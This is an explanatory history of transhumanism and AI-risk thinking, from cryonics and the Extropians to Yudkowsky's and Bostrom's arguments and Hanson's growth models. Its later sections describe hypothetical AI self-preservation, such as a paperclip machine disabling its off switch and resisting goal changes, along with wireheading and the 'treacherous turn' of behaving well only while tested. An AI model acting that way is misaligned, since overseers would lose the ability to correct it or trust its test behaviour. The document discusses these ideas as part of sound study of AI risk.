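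### Cryonics and molecular machines

In 1962 Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, published *The Prospect of Immortality*. The book launched cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. Ettinger reasoned that a body in liquid nitrogen would not decay, because chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures. Since medicine seemed to improve constantly, he thought future doctors might be able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever the patient had died of.

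Cryonics can work only if freezing leaves enough of the brain's structure to repair, and if somebody looks after the body in the meantime. Early cryonics failed on both counts, as Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A history of transhumanist thought*. Two of the first organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and the public learned that ice crystals do massive damage to cells. Alcor, a cryonics organisation founded in 1972, later adopted vitrification, which reduces this damage. Nobody has yet revived a patient, but cryonics has great merit for people who expect progress to be slow, because patients can stay frozen until the technology to revive them exists.

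F. M. Esfandiary taught future studies in New York in the 1960s and gathered a group of optimists called the UpWingers. He changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday that year. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he defined a transhuman as a "transitional human", a link between present people and posthumans. The signs he listed included artificial limbs, plastic surgery, constant travel, androgyny and a lack of religious belief. Bostrom complains that nobody properly explained why someone who has had a nose job and flies often should be closer to posthumanity than anyone else. FM-2030 died in 2000, and Alcor preserved his body.

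Ettinger had left the method of repair to the future, and in 1986 Eric Drexler proposed one. He described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. Coal differs from diamond, and a tumour from healthy tissue, in how the atoms are arranged, so a machine that could arrange atoms at will could turn one into the other. It could also repair frozen cells or build more assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that such machines were impossible. Bostrom, who sympathised with Drexler, answered in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but this is a weak defence, since nobody has built an assembler.

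Drexler's *Engines of Creation* covers medicine, long life and space, and its chapter "Thinking Machines" is about automated engineering. Drexler separated technical AI, which solves engineering problems, from social AI, which deals with people. Engineers already used computers to help design computer chips, and he expected such programs to take over more and more of the work, until people only had to state what a product should do. He thought hardware built with assemblers might run about a million times faster than a brain. At that speed a machine would do a century of design work in less than an hour, though real-world tests would be no faster than before.

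Drexler's version is close to Good's loop, because a program that designs computers can improve the hardware it runs on. It assumes less than Good's, which requires a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Drexler's program might be unable to hold a conversation, but if the loop works at all, skill at engineering might be enough to start it.

### *Extropy* and its readers

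Max More grew up in Britain as Max O'Connor and later chose his new surname as a reminder always to improve. He told The Observer (1995) that the 1970s there were a miserable decade when everyone expected the world to end and nobody thought about the future. As a student at Oxford he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Morrow. In 1988 the two published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder.

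Deku-shrub, who collected the back issues, gives the magazine's first subtitle as "Vaccine For Future Shock" and its later one as "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". The magazine had published 17 issues by 1996. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the articles, lists contributions from Moravec and Finney. It also shows that More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue, under his old name, so Moravec's ideas about machines were part of the discussion almost from the start.

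More set out the philosophy in a 1990 essay, *Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy*. His definition, which *What is Transhumanism?* reproduces, covers any philosophy of life that aims to use science and technology to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human stage. Huxley had wanted man to remain man, but More dropped that condition and wrote of intelligent life rather than people. Taken literally, his definition would allow machines to replace humanity, as long as "life-promoting principles and values" guided the process.

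In *The Extropian Principles*, a manifesto he revised several times, More instead emphasised changing oneself. The August 1992 version, republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, opens with "boundless expansion" and promises an unlimited lifespan, greater intelligence and personal power, and expansion into the universe. More (1998) called this first principle "perpetual progress" and asked for an indefinite lifespan instead of an unlimited one.

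"Indefinite" is the more accurate word, because someone who never aged could still die in an accident. If the risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young American adult, the average life would last about 1,000 years. The French philosopher Condorcet had already wondered in the eighteenth century whether death might one day result only from extraordinary accidents or a very slow wearing out.

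More recommended raising intelligence with computer networks, faster methods of learning, meditation, and drugs that act on the brain. He expected people eventually to build their technology into themselves. He also expected life to spread through the cosmos, which would supply the energy and materials for endless growth.

The magazine's writers went into more detail about uploading. According to one estimate in a summary of More's *Extropy collection*, accurately simulating a brain would require 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹⁸ bits of memory, or about 125,000 terabytes. Kurzweil later used the same figure for operations. In a 1994 article for *Extropy*, Hanson asked how the economy would change if uploading came before other forms of AI. An employer could copy one excellent worker as often as it liked, so competition between the copies would push wages down towards the cost of running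 one more copy. This scenario doesn't require a mind more intelligent than a human's, but its outcome is hardly the personal liberation that the Principles promised.

More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. It held conferences, but Bostrom thought its email list probably mattered more. Many people first came across transhumanism on the list in the mid-1990s. Hanson, Finney and Sandberg were regulars, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky also took part. Bostrom says the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best were well ahead of anything in print.

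### More's surge

More listed artificial intelligence tenth among fifteen technologies he expected to speed up the transformation, after genetic engineering, virtual reality and fast electronic communications, and before space migration and nanotechnology. He did not single out a machine that designs its own successor. The magazine discussed life after a singularity, and some Extropians thought about little else, but More's programme didn't depend on one.

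He was also wary on principle, since he believed optimism had to be practical. He rejected faith in a better future because it meant trusting "God, State, or even extraterrestrials" to solve people's problems, and he thought such faith made people passive. Waiting for a superintelligence to deliver immortality would seem to be the same kind of faith.

More gave his objections in 1998, as one of the commentators Hanson had invited to discuss Vinge's idea. He noticed that most people doubted that engineers could build human-level AI but readily accepted that superintelligence would follow. He himself was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted the step from there to superintelligence.

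More agreed that speeding up a human-level mind would be easy, but argued that the faster mind would still have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues, and would have no more imagination than before. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much cleverer. He conceded that a superintelligence would find it easier than people do to increase intelligence further, but thought enormous gains might take years, decades or even centuries.

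More also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within days. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would carry on at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. A few superintelligences would make little difference to the economy as a whole. More expected millions of them to bring a surge of impressively fast progress, but no singularity or sudden break with the past.

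His comparison with cognitive scientists is not very convincing. They cannot rewrite their own neurons, or test a change on a copy of themselves and discard it if it fails, whereas a machine might do both. The economic argument is better. As in the example of a redesign that includes three months of human work, the slow steps limit progress however fast the machine thinks. But this assumes that a superintelligence must work through existing organisations. One that could run its own laboratories and factories would have much less reason to wait for anyone. According to the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Vinge answered More only by pointing to his own argument about fast simulations, which does not deal with money or cooperation.

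Others on the list argued about how AI research would advance. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) replied to Yudkowsky, who considered Vinge's idea correct but too abstract to debate and wanted a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge. Hanson described Yudkowsky's own analysis as relying on a few big wins. He suspected that progress in AI instead required a great many small insights, which took years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark, another participant, asked what would happen if researchers needed a billion small insights but began to find them astronomically faster. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate should rise so much. They were disputing the returns to research, for which neither side had any measurements.

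### A broader association

In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of every political persuasion and that academics could take seriously. Critics had accused some earlier groups of being cultish, a complaint Bostrom mentions without quite endorsing.

Pearce's hopes for transhumanism had little to do with Good's machine. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he proposed to abolish suffering in people and animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering. "Gradients of bliss" would guide behaviour in place of pain and pleasure, so a creature that touched a hot stove would feel less wonderful instead of feeling pain. Pearce cared mainly about how life feels, while More emphasised increasing people's powers. People would not need more than ordinary intelligence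 to have the life Pearce wanted for them.

The association's founding documents were a long list of frequently asked questions, on which more than fifty people commented, and a short Transhumanist Declaration. In the later wording that Bostrom reprints, the Declaration's supporters hope to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". They also acknowledge that new technology might destroy most or all of what people value, and treat reducing such risks as an urgent priority. More had also favoured careful development, but he wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". The Declaration's supporters also hold that the well-being of artificial intellects should count, alongside that of people and animals.

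The two groups differed more clearly over government. An early Extropian principle was "spontaneous order", the idea that free people can coordinate through trade and custom without a central plan. Morrow proposed a community called Extropia where members could live by their principles. He argued in the abstract of his article that such a place would protect their hopes from apathy and doubt. A list member could still obtain the article in 1998 through *Re: Wanted: Extropia Article*. More later replaced spontaneous order with "open society", which rules out authoritarian control but allows many kinds of economy.

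James Hughes, a sociologist who became the association's secretary, argued for "democratic transhumanism" in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He agreed with the Extropians that people should control their own bodies, but he wanted governments to test new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, not only the rich. By 2005, Bostrom put the association's membership at about 3,000, in more than 100 countries.

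The disagreement matters because a person who buys a better memory may earn more and be able to afford the next improvement sooner. In his contribution to the 1998 exchange, Sandberg accepted that early users of a technology gain an advantage, but he thought critics overlooked how quickly technologies spread. In the 1980s Swedes had mocked the mobile phone as a yuppie's teddy bear, and a decade later a large share of them owned one. Genetic enhancement would create a lasting upper class only if it took much longer than a human generation to spread.

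Mobile phones are an encouraging example because they became cheap, but they did more or less the same job for everyone. A drug that doubled the speed of research could put the first laboratory to use it far ahead before a second one got hold of it. The history of consumer goods is less reassuring the faster the takeoff is. Sandberg saw this danger and asked whether one small group might come to dominate everybody else.

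### Factor X

People on both the religious right and the environmentalist left opposed using technology to expand human capacities. Bostrom, who was a party to the dispute, calls them bioconservatives and says they worried more that enhancement would succeed than that it would fail.

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that mastery over human nature would drain the meaning from birth, sex, work and the course of a life. He admitted that people's revulsion at a new technique is not an argument against it, but thought that in crucial cases it expressed a wisdom that reason could not fully put into words. But people have felt the same revulsion at things they later accepted. Haldane had made this point in *Daedalus*, where he wrote that every biological invention at first looks like a perversion.

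Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on the same council, called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. His concern was equality:

1. People differ in strength, intelligence and almost everything else, but liberal democracies give them equal rights.
2. These rights depend on something that all human beings share, which Fukuyama called Factor X and did not define.
3. Enhancement might alter or destroy Factor X in some people.
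4. Equal dignity and equal rights would then lose their foundation.

Bostrom answered in 2004 that the argument fails however one defines the shared essence. It is hard to see why rights should depend on something as narrow as a particular set of genes, and a longer life or a better memory would not take away something broader, such as the capacity to act morally. He argued elsewhere that posthumans could have dignity too, and that recognising it need not reduce anyone else's.

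This is a strong reply to Fukuyama's claim about the basis of rights. It has less force against a more practical fear that the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi raised in 2002. They predicted that posthumans might regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first. They therefore wanted the law to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. The threat they described comes from a difference in power, and would remain even if everyone agreed that both groups had equal rights.

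Bostrom replied that better health or memory was unlikely to lead to genocide. He also distinguished improvements that help only by putting one person ahead of another, such as extra height, from those that also benefit others, such as a stronger immune system, and argued that society should promote only the second kind. His reply seems right for gradual medical enhancement, such as parents choosing a gene that protects their child against asthma.

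But he made one large exception. If people became able to create a single entity that could destroy humanity, such as a superintelligent machine, he thought that creating it without a thorough analysis of the risks and adequate safety features could indeed be a crime against humanity. His defence of enhancement therefore works best for small, widely shared changes, and an intelligence explosion might be neither small nor widely shared.

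### Posthumans without an explosion

Bostrom stated that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies" as superintelligence, uploading and assemblers. He pointed to methods that already existed or seemed likely within decades, such as genetic screening of embryos, drugs for memory and mood, artificial limbs and treatments for ageing. Together they might change human life profoundly. He also reported that transhumanists disagreed about the singularity, and that some thought AI would never bring very sudden change. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) likewise listed artificial intelligence alongside molecular nanotechnology as one anticipated technology among others.

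He was right about transhumanism as a view of what people may and should do. Someone can favour a cure for ageing without believing one is near. The hope of becoming posthuman is more demanding. The methods on Bostrom's list would mostly produce what he calls transhumans, moderately enhanced people with capacities between ours and those of posthumans. Screening embryos does nothing for adults, and no known drug makes anyone a genius.

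Moravec's uploading and Drexler's assemblers would go much further, and ordinary research might in principle achieve either. In his comments on Vinge, Bostrom expected that if assemblers came first, progress would be very fast but there would be no singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems before they could make most things that way. He also thought cheap computing power from assemblers would probably lead to superintelligence within a fairly short time. If so, posthuman technologies might cause the intelligence explosion rather than result from it.

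An intelligence explosion would mainly make progress faster, which mattered a great deal to people who wanted to live to see the results. A cure for ageing in 300 years would fulfil the hope for humanity but come too late for readers of *Extropy*. Those who expected slow progress could sign up with Alcor for cryonic preservation, while those who expected a singularity by 2030 might try to stay healthy until then. The wish to survive gave them a personal reason to find early dates attractive. That isn't evidence for or against the dates, but it is a good reason to examine the arguments for them carefully.

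## Yudkowsky and Bostrom: from hastening the singularity to guarding against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both started out as transhumanists and took part in the Extropians' email list in the 1990s. They later became the best-known people to warn that superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky's change of mind is easier to follow because he posted his plans on the web as he made them, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays about what was wrong with them.

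### The plan of 1999

Yudkowsky got the idea of the singularity from Vinge. In a message to the list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would one day reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He said he agreed at once and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He wrote that the essay explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity and offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get there as fast as possible. Two years later, in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he nevertheless offered "educated guesses" about life after the singularity.

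Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, explained how to bring about the singularity with a seed AI, which would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. Good's argument had begun with a machine already far more intelligent than any human. Starting lower would make a seed AI easier to build, but it would then have to improve itself through the whole human range. The plan therefore relied even more than Good's argument on returns to research staying high.

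Yudkowsky thought no single project could afford to write such a program. He wanted volunteers to develop the core as open-source software and companies to pay for the rest by buying early versions as tools for finding errors in programs. He called source code the "ancestral savannah" of machine intelligence, because people have a part of the brain devoted to vision but none devoted to code. Once an industry had grown up around the software, a non-profit institute would fund the final stage and run "the Last Program" on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians, and he was prepared to evade regulation, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China.

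Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, though he set these dates as deadlines and did not claim they were the most likely ones. The AI was to improve itself until it surpassed the human level, had enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and could "decide what to do next". In July 2000 he and his supporters set up the Singularity Institute with start-up money from Brian Atkins. By then he believed that a small private team could build the AI, and he dropped most of the scheme for an industry.

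### Two responses to nanotechnology

The deadlines came from a fear of Drexler's molecular machines. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *Raised in Technophilia* that he had grown up seeing people who worried about technology as enemies of progress. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts argue that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with unbreakable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. While winning this argument, he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He kept his plan but changed his reason for it. He now thought AI had to come quickly so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

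Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in April 2000. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired, he wrote that a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998 had made him take intelligent robots seriously, and he expected computers to be powerful enough for them by about 2030. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves, so that a single machine could become a great many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader worked out that a machine that copied itself every six minutes would become about a thousand machines in an hour and a billion in three. Another reader wondered why anyone would design a machine that could feed on any material it touched.

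Joy also feared that small groups could build such things, since they would need knowledge but not the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any ban, but Joy could point to the United States, which had unilaterally given up biological weapons. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against such weapons and secretly continued to develop them.

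Joy became alarmed independently of Yudkowsky, after reading Kurzweil and Moravec. He saw intelligent machines as one of the dangers, while Yudkowsky still expected them to rescue humanity. Racing to build AI before nanotechnology makes sense only if the AI will be on humanity's side, and Yudkowsky thought he had an argument that it would be.

### Why a superintelligence would be good

Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed his reasoning of 1997 from memory. In outline, it ran:

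1. Perhaps nothing matters and all outcomes have the same value. In that case, no choice is better than any other.
2. This possibility therefore drops out of any comparison between choices, and one may act as if some outcomes really are better.
3. People have argued for 2,500 years about which outcomes these are, so the question is probably too hard for them.
4. A superintelligence could find the answer, and would act on it.
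5. Building one is therefore right if anything is. If it wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be.

The second step works as arithmetic. Let p be the probability that something matters, and G the amount by which building the machine is then better than not building it. The overall advantage of building it is

p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = p × G

which is positive however small p is.

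The mistake is in the fourth step. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that a reason able to compel every possible mind would be the same thing that people mean by "right". Perhaps no reason compels every mind. People would still prefer to go on living, and a machine could still pursue some goal that had nothing to do with them. If this has a probability of q and would cost people an amount L, the advantage becomes

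p × G − q × L

and the second term does not drop out. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, building the machine is worthwhile only if it is more likely to find the right goal than to follow a harmful one. Good had run a similar risk in 1982 when he considered leaving the problems of ethics to an ultraintelligent machine.

### How the argument came apart

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes a doubt that Yudkowsky had in 2000 and considered minor. Some people, he realized, might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could have dismissed this on his own premises, because if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect anyone's wishes. But such people would have a motive to support a rival project, and he found the idea of a fight over the intelligence explosion unbearable. He also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably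 prefer to live. He therefore began to work out a fallback morality, in case superintelligent minds did not derive their motives from logic.

Yudkowsky later thought that his reasons for starting this work hardly mattered. The important thing was that he now had to specify what the machine should do in terms a programmer could use, and could no longer just appeal to "rightness". The result was a book-length text, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), in which "Friendly" meant benevolent. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the text dealt with how to build up a machine's goal system, but not with the content of the goals or the design of the intelligence.

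In a draft released to the Extropians' list, the Singularity Institute described several ways a machine's goal system could go wrong. In a "subgoal stomp", a means to an end displaces the end. In "wireheading", a machine tampers with its own measure of success instead of achieving its goal. To allow for programmers' mistakes, Yudkowsky proposed that the machine treat their statements about its highest goals as evidence of what those goals ought to be. It could then accept corrections that a machine with a fixed goal would have reason to resist.

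Friendly AI also gave reason to worry about the growth in computer power that Moravec had looked forward to. In *Creating Friendly AI*, another version of the same summary, Alex_Altair explains that with enough computing power, programmers might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it well. A Friendly AI requires that understanding, which faster computers do not supply. Cheaper computing therefore makes a dangerous machine easier to build relative to a safe one. On this view, each doubling of computer power leaves less time to work out a safe design.

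In 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He gave up this plan only when he was trying to write a science fiction story, as he recounted in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The plot involved a purely physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought behind it. He realised that this effect, natural selection and human intelligence all confine the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

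In this picture, a mind has a model that predicts the results of its possible actions, and a utility function that scores those results. Replacing the utility function would make the same machinery steer towards a different future. Greater intelligence improves the predictions and the search for effective actions, but it does not correct the scores. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run".

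*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates this realisation to late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby) puts it in 2003. Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure of the order of events and that people who were there have corrected him once. He was also telling the story to teach his readers how to reason, which may have made it tidier. But his surviving texts confirm the general direction of the change. In 1999 he planned a machine that would decide for itself what to do next, and two years later he wrote a book about making such a machine benevolent.

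### Stopping, and being overtaken

Yudkowsky decided not to proceed until he knew how to do it safely. He had long argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking, but he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk any smaller. Saying "I'm not ready" also lowered his standing among AI researchers, who respected people with code to show.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on the essay. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably be overtaken, and the work would not affect the future. He also expected that people who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in getting there faster unless the plan led somewhere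 good. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module to add later, because doing the right thing was all the AI would do.

Legg and Yudkowsky could both be right. A careful project may lose the race, and a careless winner may destroy everyone, including itself. If so, no single project can solve the problem by changing its own pace, and the only remedy is to slow down or change all of them. Yudkowsky did see one alternative, which was to enhance human intelligence. In a December 2002 message that a reader quoted, he said he would like organisations to work on this, but he thought it would take at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering.

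One reader asked how far such large errors had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current views. The question was fair, since he had shown that his argument for hurrying was unsound, but not that a superintelligence would be dangerous. He needed separate arguments for that, and Bostrom gave them their best-known form.

### Bostrom and the arithmetic of delay

Bostrom's early work was about when superintelligence would arrive. In an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) counted an intellect as superintelligent only if it outdid the best human minds in wisdom and in dealing with people, as well as in science. He added postscripts to the paper in 1998, 2000, 2005 and 2008. By 2002, though, his attention had moved to what might go wrong. That year he published a survey of existential risks, which he defined as anything that would destroy intelligent life originating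 on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. One risk on his list was a badly programmed superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

In 2003 Bostrom compared the loss from delay with the loss from disaster. If people or their descendants could flourish for another billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth at least as much, since on average it adds 1% of the entire future. Bostrom concluded that a small gain in safety justified an enormous delay, which reverses Yudkowsky's interim meaning of life.

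The calculation gives people who might live millions of years from now the same weight as people alive today. Bostrom acknowledged that speed also matters to anyone who cares mainly about the living. About 60 million people die every year, and nearly everyone alive today would die during a delay of even a century.

Bostrom's path was more gradual than Yudkowsky's. He had helped to write the transhumanists' declaration of 1998, which already named the risk of destruction, and he later spent more and more of his time on that risk. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the warning to a much wider public. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile, quotes him as saying that, faced with an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". By then he was careful about dates. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he considered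 human-level machines very likely if science continued to progress, with superintelligence shortly afterwards, but wrote that it was difficult to predict how long this would take.

### Intelligence and goals

The alarm depends on two claims, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. Yudkowsky listed both when he asked Bryan Caplan, an economist sceptical of the danger, which claims he denied.

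According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of Yudkowsky's wording had too much jargon for him to judge. Bostrom illustrated how narrow human experience is by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem to be opposites but whose brains would look almost identical under a microscope. If clever people usually share some ordinary human concerns, the reason may be their common biology, which a machine would lack.

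Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths reject the thesis. They argue that a mind that reasons well about everything else should also discover that suffering is bad. Their example is human evolution, which shaped people to have children but also gave them a general ability to reason, which they used to work out morality. The usual reply is that a machine might know what is right without being moved by it, just as a person can understand the rules of a game and have no wish to play. The example also gives a designer good reason to worry, because it describes creatures that became intelligent and stopped serving the purpose for which they had been selected.

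Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It does not imply that harmful goals are likely, since engineers do not choose goals at random. Instrumental convergence is meant to show why even a goal that sounds harmless could be dangerous. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008.

A machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips could make more of them by preventing its owners from switching it off. If it makes a million a day and will be switched off in 20 days, obeying yields 20 million more paperclips. Disabling the switch would stop production for ten days but let the machine run for a thousand days in all, yielding 990 million. Survival is therefore useful to the machine even though its goal doesn't mention it, and the same calculation applies to making stamps or computing digits of pi. Extra materials, energy and computers also help with nearly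 every goal, as does preventing anyone from changing the goal. In the wording that Caplan reprinted, the machine doesn't hate you, "but you're made out of atoms" it can use.

Whether a machine has reason to resist its owners depends on its goal and its chances of winning. A machine whose goal was to make exactly one paperclip would have little reason to resist once it had made one, though it might keep checking that it had. A machine that expected to lose a fight with its owners would do better to cooperate. Bostrom warned that a weak machine with a harmful goal therefore has a reason to behave well while people are testing it and to stop when it becomes strong enough, a danger he called the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a machine is safe if the machine can tell it is being tested.

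Neither thesis implies that a machine will become powerful enough to act on such reasons. Yudkowsky and Bostrom relied on a version of Good's intelligence explosion for that claim. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the machine's goals but still believed that a seed AI could rapidly improve itself. His later alarm, like his earlier hope, is therefore poorly supported if returns to research fall quickly.

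### New institutions and the old hope

The Singularity Institute kept its name for more than ten years after its founder had changed his mind about its purpose. From 2006 it held a series of public conferences called the Singularity Summits. Kurzweil, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke at the first, at Stanford University, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposed much of what they wanted. By then the institute had reversed its original aim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues stated that it existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

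Yudkowsky complained that the word "singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and said that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit and the name to Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had co-founded, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". It would hold workshops and pay people to work on the theoretical problems.

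Bostrom had meanwhile founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It gave researchers, including Sandberg, a place to study extinction and superintelligence within a university. Oxford closed it in April 2024.

The people who raised the alarm still hoped for the benefits. In his post *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected an unfriendly machine by default but still aimed to build a Friendly one. Its goals would have to survive perhaps a billion successive changes to its own program. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they would survive all billion changes would be about 37%. By 2025, in a book with Nate Soares, he was arguing that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

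Yudkowsky (2004) kept part of the 1997 argument in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agreed. He still left the hardest moral questions to the machine, but it would now look for the answers in human minds instead of in pure logic. The proposal assumes that better-informed people would agree on enough to guide the machine. If they did not, it would have few instructions, or its designers would have to decide whose wishes counted.

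The hope of an endless and enjoyable life lasted too. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring, and whether a steady increase in fun would require an exponential increase in intelligence. Years later, after his change of view, he replaced the page with a longer series of essays on the same subject. Vinge had worried that an immortal mind that never grew would come to resemble a loop of tape. But if Yudkowsky's exponential relation held, a mind might have to double its intelligence for each equal step in enjoyment, so ten steps would take about a thousand times its original intelligence. Bostrom returned to similar questions in *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what people would do with their lives if machines had solved all their practical problems.

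## The dispute over how fast an intelligence explosion would be

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings are most urgent if a machine could outgrow human control before anyone had time to react. Good had predicted an explosion but gave no way to calculate its speed. Between 1998 and 2014, four writers tried to restate his prediction so that evidence could support or undermine it. The first was Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec and Vinge, and he began with the history of the world economy.

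### Three speeds of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, assembled 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures are really estimates of population, on the assumption that people lived near subsistence. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fitted the whole series well. To join two periods he used the formula

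output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode of growth, y is the new one, and a larger a makes the switch more abrupt. Farming replaced hunting sharply (a = 2.4), perhaps because both needed the same land. Industry grew up alongside farming much more gradually (a = 0.094).

| Mode | Output doubles every | Year it becomes dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
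| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

The economy of the 1990s doubled about every 15 years. Hanson thought this was slower than the industrial mode's full rate because the world was still partway through the slow change to that mode. If a fourth mode brought a jump in speed like one of the earlier jumps, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the next change was much less certain. Estimates based on how many times output doubled in the two earlier human modes put it in 1976 or 1996, both already past, while other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

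Hanson tested the method on data up to 1900. A version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version in the table, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. That version has also been inaccurate since, because it implies that growth should be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. But the world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years.

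Hanson's estimates of the economy's doubling time in the next growth mode varied a good deal. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the Extropians' list, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years. A later version of the paper (Hanson 2000) wrote of days, but said that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he said that earlier jumps had made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, and expected a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the 15-year doubling time he mentioned there by those factors gives three weeks to three months, while starting from 6.3 years gives roughly his answer.

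A more basic problem is that there have been only two such jumps in human history. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could produce the same record. Hanson did compare his model with a single accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for his own. But that curve has far fewer adjustable numbers, so it was bound to fit less closely.

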